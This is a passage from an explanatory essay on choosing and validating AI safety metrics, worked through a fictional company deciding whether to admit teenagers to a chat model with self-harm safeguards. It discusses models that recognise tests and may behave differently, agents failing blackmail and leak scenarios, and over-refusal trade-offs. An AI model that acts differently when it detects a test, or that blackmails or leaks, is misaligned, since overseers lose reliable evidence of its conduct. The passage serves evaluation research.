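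The interviews were essential. One project initially reported 238 changes, among which programmers had wrongly classified 46 errors as clerical slips, such as miscopying a line. In one case, the programmer had actually forgotten several lines of a subroutine. A manager who relied on the raw forms might have tried to reduce copying mistakes when the problems were in design and programming. Knowing the goal helped the analyst decide which mistakes on the forms were worth an interview, though it did not make the data accurate.

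The corrected data showed that few problems came from changing requirements or from the design of the whole system. Most errors came from individual programmers' work on single routines. Basili and Weiss concluded that this organisation would benefit from more control over how programmers wrote routines and more effort to prevent errors at that stage.

The researchers were surprised to find so few errors at the interfaces between parts of the system, because other engineers often blamed interfaces for errors. The principal designer explained that the team had built similar systems before, knew which changes to expect, and reused a design that made those changes easy. The finding was useful to this team, but it would have misled a team building something new into thinking that interfaces were not a serious problem. The context part of a goal is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, and safety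 figures need it at least as much as error counts do.

### From a count to an action

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939 covers much of the same ground but connects measurements more closely to decisions. The current edition, *Systems and software engineering — Measurement process* (2017), recommends no particular measures. It describes a process for choosing them and emphasizes that measurement should lead to action rather than just accumulate data.

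An annex to the standard contains a model with seven main links. ISO/IEC's *Software Engineering* (2002), the final draft of the first edition, illustrates them with a manager who wants to know whether programmers are writing code fast enough.

The information need is what the manager has to learn, in this case the status of the coding. The measurable concept is an idea about which properties are relevant to that need. In this example, the idea is that progress depends on how much work the plan required by now and how much of that work the programmers have done. An attribute is a property that a person or a tool can distinguish, such as how complete a unit of code is.

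A base measure captures one attribute by a stated method. The example has two base measures. One is the number of units due by today, found by counting, and the other is each unit's percentage complete, found by asking the programmers. A derived measure combines two or more values of base measures. In the example, it is the sum of the percentages for all the units due.

An indicator combines these measures with decision criteria, which are thresholds, targets or patterns that show when to act or investigate further. In the example, the manager divides the sum of the percentages by 100 times the number of units due, and treats the project as on schedule if the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1. If 40 units are due and their percentages add up to 3,400, the ratio is 3,400 ÷ 4,000, or 0.85, so the project is behind schedule. The last link, the information product, is the indicator plus an explanation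 in language the manager uses.

Separating the steps that produce a number makes it easier to see which one is wrong. Practical Software Measurement's *Measurement Information Model*, a chapter from a handbook that uses the same model, notes that programmers' estimates of their own progress can be wishful. It suggests counting only the units that meet explicit criteria for completion. If 28 of the 40 units met them, the ratio would fall to 0.70. The manager would have changed one base measure but not the information need or the decision criteria.

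The standard's main addition to Goal Question Metric is decision criteria. A team can complete a Goal Question Metric plan, with goals, questions, metrics and even predictions, without stating what it will do about the results. However, the standard also accepts criteria that lead only to "further investigation". An AI developer could comply by promising to look into any bad score, and an outsider still wouldn't know whether the score could delay a launch.

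Goal Question Metric is better than the standard's model at making people write down whose viewpoint matters and where the results apply. It therefore makes sense to choose the questions with Goal Question Metric, then use the standard's model to specify the metric that answers each one.

### Starting from threats and places of use

Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs, an AI security company, developed a procedure for testing dangerous capabilities that follows a similar order. Once it is clear who is deciding what, the evaluators describe threat models, which are general ways people could misuse the system, and then specific scenarios. In the example of attacks on critical infrastructure, they assume that the decision-maker is worried only about insiders, meaning software developers who work at the targeted facility.

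The evaluators then identify critical capabilities, those that would help an attacker most. A capability may be critical because it removes a bottleneck, does the hardest part of the work or allows an attack on a much larger scale. Insiders can already program and know something about the facility, so the evaluators rule out tests of general programming skill and of gathering information about the target from outside. They choose to test the ability to move from one computer to another within the network while remaining able to run malicious code. A team that started with existing tests might well have chosen programming, because it has many benchmarks.

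The last step is to set a threshold at which the capability becomes dangerous. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on it while designing the test, because disagreeing then does far less harm than disagreeing about a result. One threshold they suggest is code that would, with high probability, move through the network without standard security products detecting it. Experts could still argue about what "high probability" and "standard security products" mean, so a working version would need a percentage and a list of products.

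The procedure needs some adjustment for the decision about teenagers, where the main worry is how the model treats a vulnerable user rather than what it can do for an attacker. Critical failures, such as giving a method of self-harm or not responding to a disclosure, would replace critical capabilities.

Where people will use a system matters as much as what it can do. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, ask what a manager could do with an "11% hallucination rate" without knowing 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions. They also describe safety filters that detect terms such as "self-harm" and respond to a public health campaign the same way as to a person in crisis. A count of these flags would be precise and easy to produce, but it would combine cases that call for opposite responses.

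In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose that an organisation write a Context Brief before choosing any metrics. The brief records who is involved, how they work, which decisions are coming up and what evidence those decisions need. It also links people's concerns to constructs and to things an evaluator could observe. Their example is a railway operator with 1,000 employees that is considering an AI tool to rank job applicants. Staff ask whether the tool will save time or create more work, and this concern becomes the construct "productivity". They also ask whether it will shift liability onto frontline workers, and this becomes "accountability".

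These labels are still broad, and two evaluators could measure "accountability" in different ways. The brief is more useful when it distinguishes between what evaluators can learn from a model's outputs and what they can learn only by watching people use it. The ranking tool might influence recruiters by putting some applications at the top of the list, and testing the model alone would not show whether tired recruiters read further.

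*From More to Better*, the 2026 paper on combining experiments with other evidence, also recommends giving each metric a clear role in decisions. Some metrics are guardrails, which can block a launch even if average quality has improved. Others are only for learning, and the paper describes experiments at Netflix that test a theory about users and will never lead to a launch. Labelling a metric's role takes almost no effort, and it prevents later arguments about whether a figure that engineers collected out of curiosity should stop a release.

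### Two worksheets for the teenage decision

The head of product at the invented developer can now fill in the parts of a goal. The object is the chat model with its present self-harm safeguards. The purpose is to decide whether to open it to teenagers as it is, open it with restrictions, or delay. The issue is dangerous or unhelpful replies to users who ask about self-harm or disclose it. The viewpoint is hers, and the context is ordinary conversations with users aged 13 to 17 in the first six months.

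Six questions follow from this goal. The last column shows how far the existing refusal rate answers each of them.

| Question | Possible metric | What the 98% refusal rate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| How often will teenagers raise self-harm? | Share of teenagers' conversations in which it comes up | Nothing |
| How often will the model give dangerous information or encouragement? | Share of test conversations with at least one dangerous reply | A partial answer, for single messages written as if by adults |
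| How often will it fail to direct a distressed user to help? | Share of disclosures after which no reply offers suitable help | Nothing, and a flat refusal counts as a success |
| Do its replies get worse in long conversations? | Difference in dangerous replies between early and late messages | Nothing |
| How much would restrictions help? | The same shares with a session cap; what follows an alert to parents | Nothing |
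| What would teenagers do during a delay? | Share who would use another chatbot, and how that chatbot does on the same test | Nothing |

The refusal rate partly answers one of the six questions. It provides no information on the two about restrictions and delay, so it could not have helped the head of product choose among her three options even if it had measured dangerous replies perfectly.

The second worksheet uses the standard's model to specify one new metric, which combines the second and third questions. The worksheet lists the refusal rate beside this metric.

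| Link | New metric | Existing refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Information need | Whether replies to distressed teenagers are good enough with present safeguards, or with a session cap | None written down |
| Measurable concept | A good reply avoids dangerous content and offers a way to get help | A safe model declines |
| Attribute | Whether a conversation contains an inadequate reply | Whether a reply declines the request |
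| Base measures | Conversations that clinicians read; conversations they judge inadequate | 1,000 prompts; 980 refusals |
| Derived measure | The second number divided by the first, with and without the cap | 980 ÷ 1,000 = 98% |
| Indicator with decision criteria | Within the limit under present safeguards: open. Within it only with the cap: open with restrictions. Above it in both cases: delay | None |
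| Information product | A page explaining both results, their margins of error and what the test left out | "98%, up from 96%" |

The refusal rate is measured soundly, but it isn't tied to a stated information need or a decision. An information need added now would probably describe whatever the test happens to measure, so the team should write it without looking at the 98% result.

Before the test, the head of the safety team predicts that clinicians will find 4% of conversations inadequate, and the clinician advising the team predicts 20%. The head of product says she would open the model as it is at 4% but not at 20%. The metric looks useful for this decision because two informed people expect results that would lead to different choices. The head of product still has to set the exact limit before anyone runs the test.

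The worksheet also shows what the team can't learn from this kind of test. The team can simulate a session cap by ending conversations early, but to learn how a parent responds to an alert at eleven at night, it would need to run a small pilot with families who have agreed to take part.

### Evidence from software organisations

The evidence that stating the decision before choosing the measure leads to better decisions is thin, and most of it comes from people who developed or promoted the method. Basili and Weiss used their procedure on five projects in two organisations and answered most of the questions they had started with. They did not compare these projects with others that had chosen metrics differently. They thought controlled experiments on real software projects were impractical, and said their data could not isolate the effect of any single factor.

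van Solingen and Berghout report several successes from Schlumberger. In one of them, a team measured how often other people interrupted its developers, changed how it worked and communicated, and cut the number of interruptions significantly. The gain in productivity was large enough to measure. But people often change their behaviour when they know that someone is monitoring it, as Basili and Weiss warned, so some of the improvement might have followed from any visible attempt to count interruptions.

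The effort required is better documented. Using records from six measurement programmes, van Solingen and Berghout estimate that an organisation's first programme takes about 1,146 hours of work. A later one takes about 512 hours, which is three months of one person's time, and about two thirds of those hours go on preparing and holding five sessions at which the project team discusses the results. This is much more work for a safety team than running a benchmark overnight, although a single release decision needs far less than a year-long programme.

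The newer procedures for AI have even less evidence to support them. Gekker and colleagues say that experiments to validate their guidelines would be valuable future work, and Holmes and colleagues use the railway operator to illustrate the method, not to test it.

The software cases show that ordinary engineering teams can follow the procedure, and that it exposes unused data as well as data that people need but don't have. The case for using it in AI safety rests mainly on a simpler argument that needs no trial, which is that a figure can't improve a decision unless it can change one. We don't yet know how often starting from the decision produces a better figure, or whether the improvement is worth 512 hours.

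### Disputed goals and too many metrics

Goals such as "keep teenagers safe" are vague, and people who agree on the words may want different things. At the invented company, the lawyers might care most about dangerous instructions, the clinician about teenagers who get no help, and the sales staff about families who go elsewhere. Critics could reasonably say that starting with goals only makes the company face the same difficulty earlier.

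Stating the decision first does move the argument to an earlier meeting, but that is a better place for it. A team that avoids the argument will still end up with a metric that favours someone. The refusal rate, for example, suits the lawyers because the model scores better when it declines to answer. Van Solingen and Berghout recommend interviewing team members separately so that they don't influence one another, and turning their answers into questions for everyone to review. If the lawyers and the clinician still disagree about which mistake is worse, no measurement will settle the matter, and the head of product has to choose.

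The draft ISO standard suggests that stakeholders rank their information needs and the organisation average the ranks. This is quick but risky for safety, because five people with a mild interest in costs can outvote the one person who knows about self-harm. Holmes and colleagues want the process to include people whom the choice of criteria could disadvantage, which here means teenagers and their parents. Even then, an average is less useful than hearing why someone ranked a need first.

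The method also tends to produce many metrics. Six questions with two metrics each, measured for a model with and without restrictions, make 24 numbers. van Solingen and Berghout found that a measurement programme could handle at most three goals, and that even three were difficult. *From More to Better*, whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reports that they agreed each metric needs a role but disagreed about how to control the total. Some wanted better systems for running and inspecting large numbers of tests, and others wanted to track how each metric relates to the organisation's main objectives.

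A written decision at least gives the head of product a reason to drop questions and metrics. If no plausible answer to a question would change her choice, she can drop it along with its metrics. For example, if she would never delay for more than a month, whatever teenagers did in the meantime, the sixth question becomes much less important and she can save the cost of the survey. The ISO draft similarly allows organisations to remove measures that no longer meet a current need, though companies rarely remove a benchmark once it is in their standard report.

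Worksheets can become a burden. Some contributors to *From More to Better* wanted experimenters to write down hypotheses and causal diagrams before every test, while others warned that this produces false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. The paper's compromise is to ask for a little structure and give people something useful in return, such as an automatic sample size calculation. Two pages seem reasonable for a decision about admitting teenagers, but not for every rerun of a regression test.

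### Old series and unforeseen risks

Replacing a metric breaks its trend line, so the company could no longer compare new models with old ones if it switched entirely to clinicians' judgements. Practical Software Measurement suggests standardising base measures and letting indicators change, because what people count tends to last longer than the questions they ask about it. If the company keeps its test conversations and the clinicians' judgement of each one, it can later calculate a different share from the same records. It can also run the old and new tests side by side for one or two releases to see how their results relate.

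The company can keep the old refusal test as an easy way to monitor new versions of the model, with a separate rule for acting on it. For example, an engineer might read the new failures whenever the score falls by two points. The test would then help the engineer decide whether to investigate, but it wouldn't be evidence for the head of product's choice. A company can keep several inherited metrics this way, provided that it labels them as monitoring metrics and doesn't put them in the launch announcement when they happen to look good.

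The most serious weakness of starting from known goals is that it produces no questions about risks nobody has imagined. Basili and Weiss had a mild form of this problem. They thought about their goals throughout five years of data collection, but realized only during the analysis that they wanted to know how long each error had stayed in the software. Programmers could easily have reported this when they corrected an error, but attempts to reconstruct it afterwards failed.

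AI products make the problem worse because people keep finding new uses for them. *From More to Better* gives the example of a company that tests a coding assistant for two weeks on routine debugging, after which users adopt it for moving whole programs to new systems. Statisticians can adjust the results if the test had the wrong mixture of tasks, but they can't learn anything from it about a task it didn't include. Most safety benchmarks already concentrate on known risks, and a strict rule that every test must serve a stated decision could make them do so even more.

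A developer should therefore reserve part of its testing budget for open-ended exploration, with no metric chosen beforehand. The NASA researchers did this on a small scale by including an "Other" box and a comment space on their form. Schwartz and Waters propose a much larger version, in which panels of people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they adapted, repurposed or abandoned them. Gekker and colleagues accept that nobody can list every threat model in advance, and recommend revising the list as testing continues.

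Exploration doesn't need a decision rule, but its findings must go to someone who can act on them. The invented company might give a fifth of its testing hours to youth workers and clinicians, who would talk to the model the way teenagers they have known might. They would report anything that worried them to the head of product before the launch meeting. If one of them finds that the model will help a 14-year-old think of ways to hide an injury from the school nurse, the safety team can add a question to the worksheet, and the head of product can hold the launch until someone has answered it.

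## Testing whether a measure captures what the decision depends on

The head of product at the invented company now has a metric tied to her choice, the share of test conversations in which clinicians find a reply inadequate. She could still choose badly if that share doesn't reflect how the model will treat teenagers. The clinicians might be marking replies down for their tone, or the test messages might read nothing like a 14-year-old's. These are problems of validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies validity theory to AI. It adopts the definition of validity in the American professional standards for testing, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use.

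### Four accounts of validity

Early testers mostly validated a test by comparing its scores with a criterion, an observable outcome such as new employees' job performance. This works for an employer, but a psychologist measuring anxiety has no single outcome that is equivalent to anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. To validate a test, researchers use this network to predict how the scores should behave, then check whether they do.

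Their example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when somebody tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends and score high on other anxiety scales, and scores on the test should have little to do with career plans. Each prediction that comes true makes ambition a less plausible explanation.

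This only persuades people who accept the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it doesn't. The invented company has the same problem because its lawyers and its clinician mean different things by "safety", and a high refusal rate is good evidence of what the lawyers mean but poor evidence of what the clinician means.

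Forty years later Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, widened the idea in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He treated validity as a judgement about what scores mean and about the actions people base on them, including the social consequences. He described two main threats to validity. A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as the refusal rate leaves out offers of help. Scores can also depend on something irrelevant, as when weak reading lowers a student's score on a history exam.

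Messick counted a bad consequence against a test's validity only when a flaw in the test helped cause it. If engineers optimize for the refusal rate and the model starts ending conversations with distressed teenagers, that is a validity problem because the harm comes partly from what the metric leaves out. But if an accurate test persuades the company to delay and some teenagers go to a worse chatbot, the company has a policy problem that a better test won't fix.

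Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, turned this broad view into a procedure. Whoever proposes to use a score writes out each inference between the raw responses and the final use, along with its assumptions, and then asks how plausible each one is. The invented team's refusal rate needs at least four inferences:

1. The grading model correctly recognises a refusal.
2. The 1,000 prompts represent adults' self-harm requests in general.
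3. Results for single messages from adults carry over to conversations with teenagers.
4. A model that declines at this rate treats teenagers well enough to admit them.

The third and fourth inferences are much weaker than the second, and another 10,000 prompts written as if by adults would not strengthen them. More prompts of that kind could strengthen the second inference, and the team would probably be tempted to add them because that is easy.

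Denny Borsboom, a psychometrician, has defended a narrower account, in which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares this account with the others and finds it too demanding for language models. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular place or addition, and nobody has reliably tied a broad capability like reasoning to internal parts. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network for research on capabilities, because Kane's procedure offers little help in working out what a word like "reasoning" means. He accepts that the tradition of Messick and Kane has more to contribute on the legal or ethical implications of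 scores.

A launch decision is that kind of use, so Kane's list of inferences is the better starting point here. Borsboom's account is still a good reason to ask what made one model score higher than another. For several of the benchmarks below, the answer has little to do with safety.

### Whether validity belongs to a test or to a use

Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955, as Messick and Kane did later, that people validate an inference from a score rather than the test itself. The same test can support one inference and fail to support another. On this view, a company can't look up whether a benchmark is valid, as it might check that a thermometer is accurate, and then use it for anything. Borsboom disagrees because he thinks validity depends on whether an attribute causes the scores, regardless of what anyone does with them.

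Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, complains that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends keeping interpretation and use together. The dispute is partly about terminology, because Cizek also wants people to defend their uses of a test, but it has practical consequences. A company that calls a benchmark "validated" invites others to reuse it, and they may not notice that the evidence concerned a different use. For example, anyone who reused OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance to make decisions about 13-year-olds would need new evidence.

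A decision-maker is safest if she requires evidence on both points, whatever she calls them. Different people may have to supply it. The safety team can check whether two clinicians give the same conversation the same verdict, but only the head of product knows what she will do with the result.

### Five checks, and which claims need them

Salaudeen and colleagues sort the kinds of validity by the question each is used to answer. The table lists the five most useful for safety metrics, with one way the invented team could apply each to its new metric.

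| Check | Question | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test items cover the relevant cases? | Ask youth workers which kinds of disclosure are missing |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of the same thing? | Have school counsellors judge the same replies by their own method |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other things? | Check that clinicians aren't simply rewarding longer replies |
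| Predictive | Do the scores predict the outcome that matters? | Compare them with the share of bad replies in a supervised pilot |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Repeat the test with slang, spelling mistakes and other languages |

The checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Youth workers can find gaps in a set of conversations within a day, whereas a pilot takes weeks and needs families' consent. A team that finds a serious gap at the first check can fix the test before spending money on the other checks.

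According to Salaudeen and colleagues, the kinds of evidence evaluators need most depend on the claim. If the claim is about something they measured directly, they mainly have to show that the items cover the subject and that the result holds elsewhere. If they measured one observable thing and make a claim about another, they mainly need evidence that the first predicts the second. A claim about a construct needs the most evidence, including convergent and discriminant evidence.

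*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by the same researchers, applies this to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer questions of this kind in these three sciences. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, because GPQA includes no engineering or medicine and no open-ended questions, and very little support to a claim about general reasoning. A company could therefore make the same score adequate evidence by narrowing its claim.

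The invented company could make at least four claims from its 98% refusal rate. It has shown directly that the model declines 98% of the prompts in the set. To claim that the model declines nearly all adults' self-harm requests, it would need to show that the prompts are typical of those requests. To claim that teenagers who disclose self-harm will get adequate replies, it would need evidence that refusals predict adequate replies. It may well find that they don't, since a flat refusal can be one of the worst replies. The fourth claim is that the model is "safe for teenagers", which the company's own staff define in different ways.

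The head of product's choice depends on the third claim, so she can set the fourth aside. The third claim concerns something clinicians can observe, and the team can work on it without first agreeing on what safety is.

### Safety benchmarks that share a label

Convergent and discriminant checks are feasible for public benchmarks, because anyone with enough computing time can run the same models on many of them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They gave benchmarks the same label, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, when the creators described similar aims. They then dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended on how models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining benchmarks, they calculated how similarly the two ranked the models, on a scale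 from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order), with 0 meaning no relation.

Two benchmarks that both measure refusal should rank models in roughly the same order. Capability benchmarks that shared a label mostly agreed on the order, but the average correlation between safety benchmarks that shared a label was 0.29 lower. Many pairs labelled refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content had correlations near or below zero. A company could therefore change which of its models looks safest by switching refusal benchmarks. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks was wider among models released since October 2024 than among older ones, so weak early models don't explain it.

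Shared methods explained some of the agreement that did exist. Two benchmarks' both using a language model as the grader was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than their having the same label. When Desai and colleagues distinguished three scoring formats instead of two, a shared label did predict similar rankings, but only about half as well as a shared format. The hypothetical team should therefore not count a second grading model's agreement with the first as strong convergent evidence. A counsellor who reads the conversations would be a more independent check.

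Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. Its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

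When developers report on bias at all, they rely on BBQ. Desai and colleagues examined 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026, and three reported BBQ accuracy. It was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A hospital that chose between two models by their BBQ accuracy might be buying the one that reasons better rather than the one that is less biased. BBQ also produces a bias score, but developers report it less often.

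Desai and colleagues do not take weak agreement between benchmarks as proof that a benchmark is badly built. A safety concept may have several parts that needn't rise and fall together, like the five signs doctors add up in the Apgar score for newborns. For example, a test of whether models refuse to give bomb recipes and a test of whether they refuse to encourage self-harm could both be excellent and still rank models differently. Cronbach and Meehl made a similar point that when two tests correlate less than expected, researchers can't tell whether the fault lies with either test or with their idea of the construct.

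Even if every benchmark is well made, a decision-maker has to look at the items rather than choose by the label. The study also left out tests that need human graders or more than one exchange, the features the head of product cares about most.

### High scores without judging safety

Evaluators can sometimes find a validity problem by calculating the score a trivial program would get. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) did this for R-Judge, a test in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and decides whether each is unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches).

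The creators of R-Judge labelled 52.7% of the records unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would therefore have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with usable results had lower F1 scores than the program, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records and scored 0.702, barely more than the program. Statisticians already knew about this property of F1, and an easy remedy is to use balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records and gives the program only 0.5.

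Suppose a company wanted a model to monitor its agents and pass suspicious records to staff. A monitor that flagged everything would be useless, because staff would have to read every record. The company would learn little about staff workload from F1, but could estimate it from the share of harmless records each model clears.

Wang and colleagues also ran three benchmarks that test models acting as agents. The two that most models completed, together with R-Judge, ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but was the worst at clearing harmless cases on R-Judge. The auditors expected some disagreement because the benchmarks test different behaviours, and they object only to using one score in place of the others. They did expect AgentHarm to agree with a separate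 test of jailbreaks, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the two after adjusting for the models' general knowledge.

The first seven models seemed to show a trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so anyone checking validity with only a few models should expect some spurious correlations.

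An even simpler program did well on an image benchmark. Situational-safety benchmarks test whether a model can tell if a request is safe given what a picture shows. For example, keeping a bonfire going is fine in a fire pit but dangerous beside trees. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six of these benchmarks in November. In the chat part of one, MSSBench, the unsafe pictures tended to be larger files. A program that called a picture unsafe whenever its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right 82.3% of the time. The program matched two of seven commercial models and beat four. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%.

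The audit doesn't show that the commercial models were using image size. Barrios and Barrios built a corrected set on which the size rule did no better than chance, and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8% on both the old set and the new one. Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on the new set. Before the correction, though, a reader could not tell a model that understood danger from one that had learned to use image size. The other five benchmarks had no such leak in the image files, although in some of them the wording of the request revealed much of the answer.

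The same audit found that models can recognise a danger and still fail to act on it. In one example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing trains, and the picture shows the user standing on the track. Two small models rated this scene as riskier than a view from above the rail yard, and one of them correctly labelled it unsafe. When the researchers gave them only the picture and the question, both models explained shutter speeds without mentioning the track. This is a reason for the invented team to have clinicians judge the model's replies, since a model that can label a message as a disclosure of self-harm may still answer it badly.

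### Safety scores and general capability

In a 2024 forerunner to these audits, Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score and found that many of the benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as the capability score did. They used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting an improvement in general capability as progress on safety. If a company's safety score rises with every larger model, the company may have done nothing specifically to improve safety.

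The finding has held up for some benchmarks and scoring methods, but not in general. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other safety benchmarks, though the average difference was only 0.04. Refusal and over-refusal were clear exceptions. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off one would not expect if both scores just tracked capability.

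How closely R-Judge results track capability depends on which score is used. Wang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models. More knowledgeable models also tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. A company should therefore test whether its own safety metric tracks capability across a good number of models, rather than assume that it does or doesn't.

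A safety metric can correlate with capability and still be sound. If a more capable model is better at noticing that a teenager asking about "a friend" is describing their own situation, teenagers benefit, and the metric should rise. The correlation becomes a problem when the decision is about something other than capability, such as whether a new safeguard was worth adding. To judge the safeguard, the team should test the same model with and without it, which keeps capability fixed.

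Lack of ability can also pass for safety. AgentHarm's safety score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes and gives no separate credit for refusing, so an agent too clumsy to finish the task would look safe. It might do little harm now, but the company couldn't rely on the score after an upgrade. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, refusals can instead pass for lack of ability. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, which they counted as incorrect answers. Someone who mistook the low score for ignorance might decide that the model needed no safeguards, even though its refusals were acting as the safeguard.

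### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It threatens validity if the model behaves differently as a result, because test results may then not carry over to ordinary use. Even with well-chosen items and careful graders, the results might accurately reflect how the model behaves in tests but not how it behaves with a teenager at home.

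Psychologists face a similar problem when they test people. Cronbach and Meehl discuss experiments in which some people are told to answer a personality test truthfully and others to make themselves look good to an employer. If scores differ a lot between the two sets of instructions, nobody should read a single score as a description of typical behaviour. Evaluators can run a comparable check on a model by giving it the same conversations with and without obvious signs of a test, such as an implausibly tidy scenario.

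The problem seems to be growing, since OpenAI reported increased signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. These signs do not prove that a model changed its behaviour, and their absence is only weak reassurance because a model might notice a test without mentioning it.

This could matter a lot for the teenage decision. Suppose clinicians find inadequate replies in 4% of the test conversations, and the model recognised the test in 60% of the conversations and gave inadequate replies in only 1% of those. The rate in the other conversations must then be (4% − 0.6 × 1%) ÷ 0.4, or 8.5%. If the next version also scores 4% overall but recognises the test in 80% of conversations, again with a 1% rate in those, its rate in the rest is (4% − 0.8 × 1%) ÷ 0.2, or 16%. The head of product would see no change in the overall rate, although the rate most relevant to real teenagers had nearly doubled.

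Those figures are reliable only if the conversations the model recognised as tests were otherwise like the rest, and they may not have been. Recognisable conversations might be the most extreme ones, or the easiest. Awareness of the test could even make a model look worse than it is, if it treats a contrived scenario as fiction and plays along. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of safety studies, gives a study the top grade for construct validity only if it has dealt with alternative explanations for its results, such as memorised answers and simple obedience to instructions. Awareness of the test now belongs on that list, and a report that doesn't address it should make weaker claims about behaviour in ordinary use.

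Evidence from real conversations avoids most of this difficulty, but a company can collect it only after some users have access. A supervised pilot with consenting families would be the team's best check before a general launch, provided the model gets the same instructions in the pilot as in the product.

### Valid but irrelevant, crude but sufficient

A metric can pass all five checks and still be useless for a particular choice. Suppose the invented team finds a test of how well a model recognises signs of depression in teenagers' writing. The test covers the subject, its scores match psychiatrists' judgments, and it predicts performance in clinics. But the head of product is choosing among three options that all use the same model, and she has already decided that any alerts to parents will depend on a separate classifier. If no plausible score would change her choice, the team can skip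 the test. Messick wrote that general evidence about what a score means may not show that the test is relevant to or useful for a particular purpose.

A team short of time may not need to settle what construct a score measures. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a score can be good enough for a decision despite disagreement about this, if it reliably predicts the relevant outcome. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests applicants on arranging blocks. He doesn't care whether they can arrange blocks, but the score may predict something he does care about.

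The invented team could write a program that searches each reply for a helpline number, a crisis service or advice to talk to a trusted adult. This is a crude proxy for adequate help because it would miss good advice in unusual words. Suppose the program finds that in 35% of the test conversations where a teenager discloses self-harm, no reply contains any of these. A clinician reads 40 of these conversations, chosen at random, and judges 36 of them inadequate. About 32% of all the test conversations about self-harm are therefore inadequate (0.35 × 36/40), before anyone has checked the rest for dangerous content. The head of product has said that she would not open the model as it is if 20% were inadequate, so she can rule that option out within a day.

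If the program had found that only 2% of the conversations lacked an offer of help, she would have learned much less. A reply can give a helpline number and then describe a method of self-harm, and the program would count it as a success. She would still have needed the clinicians to read the other 98% before opening the model to anyone.

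## Converting refusal rates into estimates of exposure

The head of product at the invented company now knows that roughly a third of the model's test conversations with distressed teenagers are inadequate, but not how many teenagers this would affect. That number depends on exposure, which is how often situations that could lead to harm arise in actual use. A benchmark doesn't measure exposure, because its designers chose how many self-harm prompts to include. If every reply that isn't a refusal is harmful, a 98% refusal rate means two harmful replies when users ask 100 times and 20,000 when they ask a million times.

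### How evaluators calculate a refusal rate

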